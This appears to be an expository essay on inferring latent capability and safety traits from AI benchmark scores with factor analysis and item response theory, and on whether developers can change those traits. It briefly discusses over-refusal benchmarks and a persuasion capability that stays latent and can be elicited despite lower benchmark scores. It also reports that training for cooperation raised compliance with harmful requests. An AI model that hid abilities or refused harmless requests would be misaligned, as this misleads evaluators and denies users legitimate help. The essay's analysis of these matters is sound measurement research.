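# Whether latent capability traits inferred from AI benchmarks can be deliberately changed

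## How traits are inferred from benchmark scores

Latent capability traits are hidden variables, such as reasoning ability, instruction following or persuasiveness, that researchers infer from AI models' benchmark scores. Researchers give the same benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them) to a large group of models, see which scores rise and fall together, and estimate a few variables that would account for the pattern. This technique, factor analysis, goes back to Charles Spearman's 1904 work on human intelligence, and researchers first applied it to large language models in 2023. Unlike psychologists, AI developers can rebuild the subjects they test, so they can try to change these traits deliberately.

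Suppose a developer tests a new language model on a battery, a set of tests that many other models have also taken. The model scores 1.8 on a factor called "persuasiveness", where the average model scores 0. The developer worries that the model will talk users into things and wants to lower the score before release. If persuasiveness is something in the model that causes it to win debates and make successful sales pitches, training might reduce it, and all the related scores would fall together. If the factor only summarises how the tested models differ from one another, there may be nothing in the model to reduce, and the developer would have to lower the scores one at a time. To tell which is the case, the developer needs to know how the 1.8 was derived from the test results.

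### From a table of scores to a factor

Inferring traits starts with a table of scores, with a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark. *IQ Test for LLMs* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses scores from 60 language models on 44 tasks, from medical questions to news summaries, and puts them all on a common scale from 0 to 10. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses scores from 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of puzzles, all from a single benchmark.

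The columns can also be single questions, with a 1 for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong one. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, imagine 100 models answering 1,000 such questions. They argue that each model's percentage of right answers is a score that does not yet measure anything, and that it becomes a measurement only if someone can explain how a property of the model produces it. The height of the mercury in a thermometer, for example, measures temperature because physicists know why mercury expands when heated.

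Factor analysis supplies a candidate explanation. (The word "model" now has to do two jobs: an AI model is a row in the table, and the factor model is the equation below.) For each AI model the equation reads:

x = Λf + e

Here x is the list of that AI model's scores, usually rescaled so that each test has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the table. The much shorter list f contains the model's positions on the hidden factors. Λ (capital lambda) is a grid of loadings, with a row for each test and a column for each factor. Each loading is the amount a test score rises when a factor rises by one standard deviation. The last term, e, is the part of the scores that the factors don't explain, such as the effects of odd instructions, a strict answer format, or random noise.

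Only x is observed. An analyst can estimate the right-hand side because the factor model makes the strong assumption that the leftovers of different tests are uncorrelated with each other and with the factors. Any correlation between two tests must then come from the factors. In matrix form this is R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ, where R holds the correlations between tests and Ψ is diagonal, so ΛΛᵀ must reproduce every correlation between different tests.

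Suppose the battery has just three tests of persuasion: how far readers shift their opinions after an essay by the AI, how many debates it wins before a jury, and how much money it raises for charity in conversation. Suppose too that one factor lies behind them, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. With a single factor, as the textbook chapter *Constructs and Latent Variables in Psychometrics* sets out, the correlation between two tests is simply the product of their loadings:

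- opinions and debates: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- opinions and donations: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- debates and donations: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

The analyst comes at this from the other end, with three correlations and no loadings. To recover the loading of the opinion test, multiply the two correlations that involve it and divide by the one that does not. The other two loadings cancel:

λ₁² = (λ₁λ₂ × λ₁λ₃) / (λ₂λ₃) = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81

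The square root of 0.81 is 0.9, and the same calculation recovers 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two tests. The 0.81 is the opinion test's communality, the share of the variation in its scores that is associated with the factor. The other 19% is specific to that test. For the donation test, the specific share is 51%.

The analyst can estimate how strongly a test depends on an unobserved factor from only three correlations. But because there are also three unknown loadings, most sets of three positively correlated tests will yield an answer whether or not one factor lies behind them. A fourth test makes it possible to check the single-factor claim. If its loading is 0.6, it should correlate 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42 with the others, and the products 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56 must be equal, as they are here (0.3024). Real correlations that clearly broke this equality would rule out a single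 factor with independent leftover variation in each test. Correlations that satisfy it do not prove that the factor causes anything, since other causal arrangements can produce the same equality.

With 44 tests, no simple formula gives the loadings, so software searches for the ones that come closest to reproducing the whole correlation table. It then estimates each AI model's factor score, its position on the factor, as a weighted sum of its test scores. Maimon and colleagues estimate these scores by regression, the usual method. Tests with high loadings and little private variation get the most weight. In the three-test example, the weights are about 0.59, 0.28 and 0.17. An AI model that is one standard deviation above average on all three tests gets a factor score of 1.04. One that is two standard deviations above average on opinions but average on debates and donations gets 1.18, so it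 looks more "persuasive" because of one test.

The zero point is also somewhat suspect, because it depends on which models are tested. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a factor analysis of how language models behave as agents, follows common practice and rescales its factor scores so that each one gives a model's standing relative to the others in the sample. The developer's model could therefore drop from 1.8 to 1.2 without changing, if the analyst added enough persuasive models to the sample.

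### How many factors

The analyst also has to choose how many factors to estimate. Adding factors always improves the fit, so a better fit is not enough to justify adding one. Most methods use the eigenvalues of the correlation table. An eigenvalue is the amount of variation along one direction through the data, measured in units of one test's variation. The three-test example has eigenvalues of about 2.28, 0.45 and 0.27, which add up to three because there are three tests. An old rule of thumb, the Kaiser rule, keeps a factor if its eigenvalue is above 1, meaning that it accounts for more variation than a single test would, so it keeps one factor in this example.

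Chance spoils the rule. In any finite sample, unrelated tests will correlate a little, and some eigenvalues climb above 1 with no factor behind them. The Kaiser rule therefore regularly extracts too many factors, as *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* explains. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn published in 1965, corrects for this. The analyst

1. generates a few hundred tables of pure random numbers, each with as many rows and columns as the real one;
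2. computes the eigenvalues of every random table;
3. compares the largest real eigenvalue with the largest random ones, the second with the second, and so on down;
4. keeps factors for as long as the real eigenvalue beats its random counterpart, usually the 95th percentile of it, and stops at the first failure.

*Risky Business*, a paper on factor analysis of survey data, reports that comparisons of the methods consistently favour parallel analysis over the Kaiser rule and the scree test, in which the analyst plots the eigenvalues and looks for the bend.

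Parallel analysis does not settle how many factors there are, though. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) plots the eigenvalues of one table of benchmark results and finds a single factor that explains almost 70% of the variance, while parallel analysis of the same table allows up to three. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies two versions of parallel analysis to the same eight indicators (scores that serve as evidence of a trait), finds three factors with one and two with the other, and cautiously concludes that there are "at least two". *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds one factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Maimon and colleagues report eight. They used the Kaiser rule and required the factors to cover 85% of the variance. With only 60 models and 44 tasks, that standard is easy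 to meet, because random numbers in a table of that shape would produce a largest eigenvalue of more than 3. Some of the eight factors may well be real, but parallel analysis would have been a stricter test.

The number of factors the analyst keeps matters to the developer because it can affect whether "persuasiveness" appears as its own factor or is absorbed into a general factor on which nearly every test loads.

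### Rotation, and how factors get their names

Say the analyst has settled on two factors. There is still a freedom left, and no amount of further data of the same kind removes it. Imagine a battery of two persuasion tests and two mathematics tests, and two sets of loadings for it:

| Test | Factor A | Factor B | Factor C | Factor D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debates won | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Donations raised | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
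| Algebra | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Geometry | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |

Factor A is persuasion and factor B is mathematics. Factor C is a general factor, and factor D is a contrast that is high for AI models that are better at persuasion than at mathematics. Both pairs imply the same correlations, 0.64 between the two tests of the same kind and 0 between tests of different kinds, because C and D are A and B with the axes rotated by 45 degrees. Replacing the loading matrix Λ with ΛQ, where Q is any rotation matrix, leaves ΛΛᵀ and the implied correlations unchanged.

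The two descriptions fit equally well but have different implications for a developer. Someone who believes in A tries to lower A and expects mathematics scores to stay the same. Someone who believes in D and manages to lower it alone will see persuasion fall and mathematics improve. Analysts usually pick a rotation by convention. The most popular, varimax, chooses axes so that each test loads heavily on one factor and very little on the rest. This makes the factors easier to interpret, but it isn't evidence that they describe the models more accurately. An alternative is confirmatory factor analysis, where the researcher decides beforehand which tests may load on which factor and fixes the other loadings at zero. With enough such zeros the axes can no longer rotate, but only because of restrictions the researcher chose.

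Romeijn and Williamson (2018), in *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling*, suggest a better way to choose between rotations. Rotations that fit the existing data equally well can predict different results from an intervention, so data from an intervention can distinguish them. If training acts on A, scores on debates and donations fall while algebra scores hold steady. The rotated axes have to describe this as a coincidence in which C and D fall by equal amounts. Romeijn and Williamson acknowledge that the argument requires some prior knowledge of how the system responds to the intervention, so it only partly solves the problem for a developer who does not yet know what a training run acts on.

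The last step is naming the factors. Maimon and colleagues gave a language model short descriptions of the tasks that loaded most heavily on each factor (roughly the top sixth), asked it for a concise label, and then revised the labels themselves. One factor draws on a test of faithful summaries and a test of symbolic mathematics, and they interpreted it as precision because small slips lose marks on both tasks. That is a sensible guess, but someone else might think the tests share long inputs or a way of grading answers. The name of a "persuasiveness" factor is likewise a guess about what its top tests share.

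### Two neighbouring methods

Many papers on AI benchmarks use principal component analysis and treat the result as if it were factor analysis. A principal component is a weighted sum of the observed scores,

t = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

with the weights set so that the sum varies as much as possible across AI models. The arithmetic runs from the scores to the component, whereas the factor model runs from the factor to the scores. Kasper and Ünlü (2013), in *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches*, write the complete version as Z = FL′, components times loadings, with nothing left over. As Kearns observes, this amounts to a factor model in which e is zero and no benchmark has quirks of its own.

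On the three persuasion tests, the first principal component accounts for 76% of the total variance, although the true factor accounts for only 65%. Its loadings are 0.90, 0.88 and 0.83, while the true loadings are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The donation test's loading is inflated the most because that test has the most variation of its own, some of which the component includes. In practice the distortion is often modest. Kasper and Ünlü simulated educational tests and found that principal components did surprisingly well compared with proper factor methods. But a component is not evidence of a hidden cause, because it is defined as a weighted sum of the test scores and its formula includes no such cause.

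Item response theory does refer to one. It works on single questions and gives the chance of a right answer:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ (theta) is the AI model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and c is the chance of guessing right. On a question with four options, c is about 0.25, so an AI model whose ability exactly matches the difficulty answers correctly about 62.5% of the time. Setting c to 0 and a to 1 for every question gives the Rasch model, which Truong and Koyejo note is the same as a one-factor model with equal loadings and an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. Item response theory and factor analysis are therefore closely related, and a doubt about whether the hidden variable is real applies to both.

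### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A benchmark score can reflect what an AI system tends to do as well as what it is able to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) separates capabilities, where more always helps, from propensities, which are systematic tendencies to behave in some way. In its example, a system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. Treating a higher score as more ability, as we have so far, would underestimate this system's ability.

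Propensities need different mathematics, because both too much and too little can cause failure. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues offer the choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless system gambles on the $500 and a timid one takes the $10, and only a system with moderate risk aversion gets it right. So they multiply two item-response curves, one rising and one falling:

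P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b_lower)) × σ(a(b_upper − θ))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, A is a constant that scales the peak to 1, and success is likely only when θ lies between the two limits. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the ordinary ability curve.

A factor analysis of persuasion tests does not separate skill from willingness unless someone designs the tests to do so. The factor will reflect whichever of the two differs between AI models. A developer who lowers only willingness may see every persuasion score fall and still release a model that persuades very well once a user finds the right prompt. Elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has, can undo such a change in an afternoon.

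### What the developer could do, and what would have to be true

Several kinds of intervention are open to the developer:

- Spend more or less computing power on training, usually by making the model bigger or smaller or by training it for a different length of time.
- Change the data the model learns from, for instance by taking out sales copy and political speeches.
- Fine-tune the base model (the product of the first long round of training) on a small, chosen set of examples.
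- Use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward.
- Write a different prompt, such as a standing instruction not to press users towards a view, and leave the model itself alone.
- Add or remove tools, such as web search or a memory of earlier conversations.
- Edit the internals, by altering particular weights or by blocking or adding patterns of activity while the network runs.

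Any of these might bring down the 1.8. To say that the developer has lowered persuasiveness by acting on the trait, however, takes an argument with four premises:

1. A stable factor exists, which turns up again with other tests and other AI models.
2. The factor is a cause of the scores.
3. It is a cause within a single model, and more than a difference between models.
4. Some available action moves it selectively.

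The first two premises are close to a definition of valid measurement that Truong and Koyejo take from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom. Under it, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Even the attribute's existence is harder to establish for AI models than for people. Kearns doubts that language models form a population in the statistician's sense, because companies may release only the models that did well in internal testing, and the mix of models changes quickly. There is a separate dispute over whether correlated scores need a common cause.

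The easiest step to overlook is the one from differences between models to changes within a single model. Every loading in this section describes how scores vary across different AI models. Typing is the standard example of why a pattern across individuals may not hold within one of them. People who type faster tend to make fewer mistakes, but any one typist who speeds up makes more. For language models, the obvious possible confounder is size. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies largely stands in for the number of parameters. If so, the factor could be stable and size could cause differences between models, but a developer couldn't use this to change a finished model, because its size is fixed.

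Changing one trait can also shift others. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) used prompts, worked examples, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to push 24 propensities in three models, and measured the effect of each push on all the other propensities. In the 237 runs that moved their target, the other propensities shifted by about a quarter as much as the target did. Overlapping questions probably explain little of this spillover, because the team had filtered out questions that tapped more than one propensity. However, they ran each combination only once. A developer might accept this much spillover, depending on which other traits move and in which direction, but in the fine-tuning runs, training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests.

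## Which traits have been found in AI systems

For the first premise of the developer's argument to hold, a factor must be stable, meaning that it reappears with other models and other tests. One very broad factor is fairly stable. AI models that do well on one capability benchmark usually do well on the rest, and almost every large table of capability scores contains a general factor. The narrower traits are much less settled. Researchers have variously reported two, three, five or eight of them, with names that only partly overlap, and neither persuasiveness nor planning is among them.

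### The first three studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) ran the first factor analysis of language models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They used the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. Using a method that weighs fit against simplicity, they found three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The three factors accounted for 82% of the variance but reproduced the correlations between tasks poorly. The comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is perfect and psychologists usually want at least 0.90, was 0.70. The RMSEA, an error measure that should be at most 0.10, was 0.26. The sample was also less varied than its size suggests, because OpenAI and Cohere made 17 of the 29 models, and many of those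 17 were the same model in several sizes or versions.

Burnell and colleagues also found that models with instruction tuning, fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, scored higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50). They suggest that a change which improves one ability might damage another. That is possible, but the tuned and untuned models also differed in maker, age and training data, so these correlations can't show what tuning would do to any one model.

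Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. They started with 3,862 models and had 591 left after removing near-duplicates. They expected to find abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, and decided in advance which tests should load on which ability. Kearns reports that they could not get an acceptable fit this way. A general factor and one smaller factor, which mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge, did fit. Every test loaded heavily on the general factor, with an average loading of 0.81, and this factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

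Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, had a more practical aim, which was to predict performance on hard tasks from cheap standard benchmarks. They collected the scores of 77 base models on eight benchmarks. The models came from 21 families, a family being one recipe at several sizes, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The first principal component took up nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. Within each family, a model's position S on the first component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of C, the amount of computation that went into training it:

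S ≈ θ log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers use computation more efficiently than others. Within a family, each tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount to S. This relationship accounted for more than 90% of the variation in S within families.

Of the three early studies, this one comes closest to describing a deliberate change, since a developer decides how much computation to use. But the fit is less impressive than it sounds, because open families usually contain only three to five sizes, and most steadily rising sets of three to five points lie close to some straight line. The component is also just a weighted sum of scores, so it would rise in the same way whether more computation improved one underlying ability or eight separate ones.

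### From one factor to eight

Later studies have mostly kept the general factor but disagree about what other traits exist. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* finds one factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks, then looks for abilities that those benchmarks might miss. Ten recent models took three tests adapted from ones that neuropsychologists use on patients. In one test, the model opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. When the boxes appeared only as an image, several models scored close to zero on the hard version, even though they could see a record of all their previous moves. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the image came with a text description that added no new information. A single factor can therefore summarise how models rank on ten benchmarks without capturing why a recent model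 fails a different test.

The eight factors that Maimon and colleagues extracted from 44 tasks include long-document comprehension, instruction following, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. The factors often don't match the usual categories. Two sets of factual questions fell under different factors, apparently because one requires physics derivations and the other requires finding evidence in a text. A test of paraphrases from the news fell under the same factor as a test about legal contracts. The eight factors don't necessarily contradict the single general factor, because the team assumed from the start that the skills are uncorrelated. Under that assumption, a general ability that improves performance on every task has to appear as one of the eight factors or be divided among them.

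*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) fitted six factor structures to the right and wrong answers of more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The simplest had only a general factor. Another had a separate, uncorrelated factor for each benchmark. A bifactor model, which combines a general factor with one extra factor for each benchmark, all uncorrelated, did best overall. It reached an RMSEA of 0.05. On held-out answers, it gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one 95% of the time.

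A more flexible version, in which the extra factors could correlate, had a slightly better RMSEA of 0.04 but scored only 77% on the held-back answers, which suggests that it had fitted noise in the data. The six unconnected factors also scored 95%. Their only disadvantage was that they could not reproduce the correlations between benchmarks (their RMSEA was 0.09). The general factor is therefore useful for explaining those correlations but adds little to the prediction of single answers. Under all six structures, some questions remained correlated in ways that the factors did not explain.

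### How much of the general factor is size?

A general factor can arise simply because a table contains both large and small models. Suppose two tests correlate only 0.2 among models of the same size, but larger models score higher on both. If size adds four times as much variance to each test as there is among models of one size, the correlation across all the models is (4 + 0.2) / (4 + 1) = 0.84. A factor analysis of such a table will produce a strong general factor that mostly reflects size.

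The early results partly fit this suspicion. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlates 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count, so size predicts about half of its variation. Size predicts a quarter of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor.

Kearns tested the suspicion on the table of puzzle scores. An ordinary model with five factors gave the leading factor 72% of the common variance, meaning the variance that the factors jointly explain, and gave the next one 16%. Kearns then made two changes. The first lets the logarithm of a model's size feed into every factor. The second replaces the straight line between factor and score with an S-shaped curve, because a score can't rise above 100% or fall far below what guessing would achieve. Kearns applied the curve by stretching the scores before the analysis. Apart from a constant and a scaling factor, each score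 B becomes

log((B − c) / (1 − B))

where c is the score that guessing would give. On a test with four options, an improvement from 60% to 65% adds 0.27 on the new scale, and an improvement from 90% to 95% adds 0.77.

With both changes in place, the dominant factor disappears and three smaller ones take over:

| Factor model | Shares of common variance | How much of each factor size predicts |
|---|---|---|
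| Straight line, size left out | 72%, 16% | 47%, 42% |
| S-curve, size left out | 41%, 37%, 14% | 53%, 37%, 39% |
| S-curve, size included | 41%, 36%, 14% | 38%, 55%, 42% |

Kearns concludes that explicitly including size shows that the general factor is illusory. The middle row is a serious problem for that conclusion, because the S-curve alone splits the factor into almost the same three parts without size in the model, and adding size then changes very little. Size also predicts the new factors about as well as it predicted the old ones. Kearns found that including size improves two indices that reward fit and penalise complexity, but it slightly worsens the RMSEA, from 0.062 to 0.068.

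The three new factors may partly reflect task difficulty. The first rises in fairly small models and loads on simple counting and parsing. The second rises in larger models and loads on tasks like spotting sarcasm. The third appears mostly in the largest models and loads on keeping track of objects as they change places. Easy, medium and hard tests could form groups like these even if they all drew on one ability, because when a test is far too hard for most models, their scores are mostly noise.

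Kearns also predicted every score from parameter count alone and then examined what was left over. The average correlation between puzzle types fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% of the total variance to 49%. If the general factor reflected only parameter count, hardly any correlation should have remained. The remaining correlation could still reflect scale in a wider sense, since parameter count leaves out how much text a model trained on and for how long.

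The effect of model size on the general factor is very consistent across differences such as who submitted a model and how they tuned it. Hardy and colleagues estimate this consistency at 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with only 0.53 for raw benchmark scores. Size therefore seems to be a dependable part of the general factor, accounting for between a quarter and a half of its variation in these samples, but nobody has yet established what makes up the rest.

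Kearns also checked whether the new factors are better at predicting unfamiliar tests by hiding one puzzle type at a time, fitting the prediction to the lowest 80% of its scores, and predicting the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the new factors and 1.47 for principal components in the style of Ruan and colleagues. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single puzzle type.

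### Safety traits

Safety tests do not produce one dominant factor in the same way. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports a factor analysis of the 134 models, out of 192, that had a valid score on every question in eight benchmarks. A single factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Three factors, labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% and raised the CFI to 0.97.

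Refusal strictness is the most convincing of the three traits. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate negatively (between −0.67 and −0.77) with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, where models score higher for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. A developer who makes a model refuse more requests of all kinds would probably raise its first two scores and lower the third, and averaging the three scores could hide the change.

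Each of the other two factors is based on only two benchmarks, which is thin support. The benchmarks behind contextual harm, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, have a correlation of 0.58. They are the only two of the eight that use string matching, a crude grading method that searches answers for particular wording, so the factor may partly reflect that method. The team acknowledges in its summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that its factor names need more validation.

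*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, analysed the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. It used a version of item response theory that allows several abilities at once. The analysis did not specify what each benchmark was meant to measure. It recovered two main dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as general reasoning and safety. Six of the ten safety benchmarks correlate with the safety dimension at between 0.84 and 0.91 in absolute value. The same two dimensions emerged whenever Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch, which rules out a fluke of the estimation. The developer needs a stronger kind of stability, which would have to be shown with new models and new tests.

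Researchers usually count BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety benchmark, but it correlates 0.85 with Ai2's reasoning dimension and hardly at all with safety. BBQ was also among the tasks that loaded most heavily on the reasoning factor that Burnell and colleagues found using much older models and a different set of tests. A developer who raised a model's BBQ score might therefore have improved its reasoning without reducing its bias.

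Even a single safety benchmark can measure several traits. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one tendency to refuse could explain 81 models' answers to 398 HarmBench requests. A statistical model with one dimension gave the actual outcomes of held-out answers an average probability of about 62% (a geometric mean, which I converted from the reported log-loss).

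The probability rose to about 77% with three dimensions, one each for direct requests, requests with a longer context and requests for copyrighted text. However, it reached about 72% with just one dimension once the team allowed each request a minimum chance of refusal, so most of the improvement did not depend on extra traits, though the rest probably did. Ai2 also found that the copyright requests in HarmBench have much less to do with safety than the other requests.

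### Why the answers differ

Side by side, the studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

| Study | AI models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Exploratory factor analysis | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | Confirmatory factor analysis | A general factor and a smaller one |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 benchmarks | Principal components | First component near 80% |
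| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | One factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Factor analysis, uncorrelated factors | Eight factors |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 puzzle types | Factor analysis with S-curve and size | Three large factors, two small |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 benchmarks | Confirmatory factor analysis | A general factor and one per benchmark |
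| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 | 8 safety benchmarks | Item response theory, then factor analysis | Three factors |
| Ai2 | 100 | 16 benchmarks | Item response theory | Two dimensions |
| Stewart and colleagues | 81 | 398 requests | Item response theory | More than one dimension |

The size of the general factor depends heavily on the range of models. A table that runs from the weak models of 2019 to the strong ones of 2025 will contain a large general factor for the same reason that a table of models of mixed sizes does. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tries to avoid this by analysing one period at a time. On four benchmarks, the first principal component accounts for 79% of the variance among models up to early 2023, 92% and 80% in the next two periods, and 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer connects the fall with the arrival of models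 that specialise in reasoning.

But the four periods contain only three, eight, seven and four models. With so few models, the first component is bound to be large. Even if scores on four tests were unrelated, it would still explain about 72% of the variance on average with three models, and roughly 60% with four. The first and last of Krakauer's percentages are therefore close to what chance would produce, and the drop to 64% is very weak evidence that the general factor is breaking up. Krakauer calls conclusions from samples this small provisional.

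Large samples have the opposite problem, because many of their models are closely related. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. The 4,576 models on the final leaderboard had only 64 architectures. If one base model happens to be good at logic and bad at dates, and 200 people upload variants of it, that chance pattern is counted 200 times and may appear as a factor.

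Parallel analysis doesn't account for this, because the rows of its random tables are independent. With 19 tests, the largest random eigenvalue is about 1.1 for 4,395 independent models but around 2 for 64. The true number of independent models is between the two, so a weak factor that passes the threshold for 4,395 models might not pass the correct one.

Researchers can remove some of the closely related models from a sample, as Ilić and Gignac did. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses 114 models, chosen so that no two models' patterns of right and wrong answers correlate at 0.8 or higher. This makes the sample more independent, but it tends to exclude pairs of models that differ only in their fine-tuning, which a developer who wants to change a trait would most like to compare.

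The choice of tests limits which factors can appear. Kearns's table contains only multiple-choice puzzles, so no analysis of it could have found a persuasiveness factor. Adding several very similar tests, on the other hand, makes a factor more likely to appear. Ten of Ai2's sixteen benchmarks came from a safety suite, and Ai2 warns that a different mix could produce different dimensions. Ruan and colleagues likewise say that their analysis depends heavily on the models and benchmarks they chose.

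Some tests drop out because they have become too easy. Stewart and colleagues began with four datasets that might measure refusal of harmful requests, but on three of them the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%. When nearly every model passes nearly every question, the scores vary too little to correlate strongly with other scores. A factor can therefore disappear from the results even though the models still have the ability. This makes the older findings hard to extend to current systems. All the models in Ai2's study came out by March 2025, the month the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped taking submissions because its benchmarks did not assess newer reasoning and agent abilities.

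### Rating the questions instead

ADeLe, a method that Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, avoids some of these problems by starting from the questions. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) describes it as using written rubrics and the demands of each question to profile an AI system's capabilities. Ai2 needed answers from 100 models to discover that BBQ depends mainly on reasoning. Someone with a rubric can read a BBQ question about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber and note, before any model has answered it, that it requires keeping track of who is who.

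Ratings of this kind stay the same when someone adds models to the sample. If a model usually passes questions up to a certain level of demand and usually fails harder ones, that level can serve as its score. A developer could then use the same scale to compare a model before and after training, whereas the scale behind the 1.8 for persuasiveness could shift.

A drawback of rating questions against a rubric is that people decide in advance which abilities to include, whereas factor analysis can reveal ones they didn't expect. If the questions that demand careful reading also tend to demand logic, the ratings cannot easily separate the two. Ratings also describe the questions, and don't always show how a model answers them. A model that saw a question during training may answer it correctly without using any of the abilities in the rubric.

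## Whether a factor is a cause or a summary

The general factor appears in capability tables often enough to support the first premise of the developer's argument reasonably well. The second premise, that the factor causes the scores, does not follow from the first. A consumer price index comes out much the same whichever shops statisticians visit, but it doesn't cause the prices it summarizes. Psychologists have argued for a century about whether general intelligence causes test scores or summarizes them, and they have found several ways tests can correlate without a common cause. The theories predict different results when a developer trains a single skill.

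### The case that the trait must exist

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that factor analysis makes sense only if the trait exists independently of the tests. They note that analysts call a factor score an estimate, and an estimate can be wrong only if there is a true value it differs from. If persuasiveness were just a weighted sum of test scores, the developer's 1.8 could be wrong only through an arithmetic error.

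In the equation x = Λf + e, the scores depend on the factor. Sociologists model socioeconomic status the other way round, because a pay rise increases someone's status but an increase in status does not produce the pay rise. Psychometricians call the first arrangement reflective and the second formative. A researcher who chooses the reflective equation has already assumed that the scores follow from the trait.

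The main alternative they reject is operationalism, the view that a trait is whatever a particular test measures. On that view, a battery of opinions and debates measures one trait and a battery of debates and donations measures another, so nobody could ask whether opinions, debates and donations all measure the same thing. Perrier (2025) comes close to this position in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that what counts as an AI capability depends on the measurement operations people choose. But Perrier also wants scales that let research groups compare their results, and a strict operationalist would struggle to justify comparing results from different tests.

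This is a good argument about what users of the factor model are committed to. It doesn't show that the commitment holds for any particular table of scores, and Borsboom and colleagues don't claim it does. They cite a 1978 demonstration in which people tossed coins. When heads and tails were scored as right and wrong answers, the results fit the Rasch model perfectly, although nobody has an ability to toss heads.

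A good fit also does not show whether a trait is continuous or a set of distinct types. Two continuous factors imply the same averages, variances and correlations as three distinct types, so benchmark scores that fit two factors might come from three kinds of AI model, such as base, chat and reasoning models. Borsboom and colleagues defend a causal claim only about differences between individuals, and leave open what happens when one individual changes.

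### If the factor is only a sum

The opposite reading is that the factor is a composite, a quantity defined by adding up its parts. Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla point out in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model* (2017) that such a quantity cannot also cause its parts. If "persuasiveness" just means whatever the three persuasion tests have in common, it cannot have caused the debate wins, just as July's average temperature cannot have made July 14th hot.

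They prefer the causal reading where there is good reason to expect a common cause, partly because it justifies analysts' routine practice of discarding the part of each score that is specific to one test. Their example is healthy eating. Someone might eat plenty of vegetables because they have a garden, and little sugar because their parents were strict. A factor analysis would treat the garden and the parents as irrelevant because each affects only one question, but both make the person's diet healthier.

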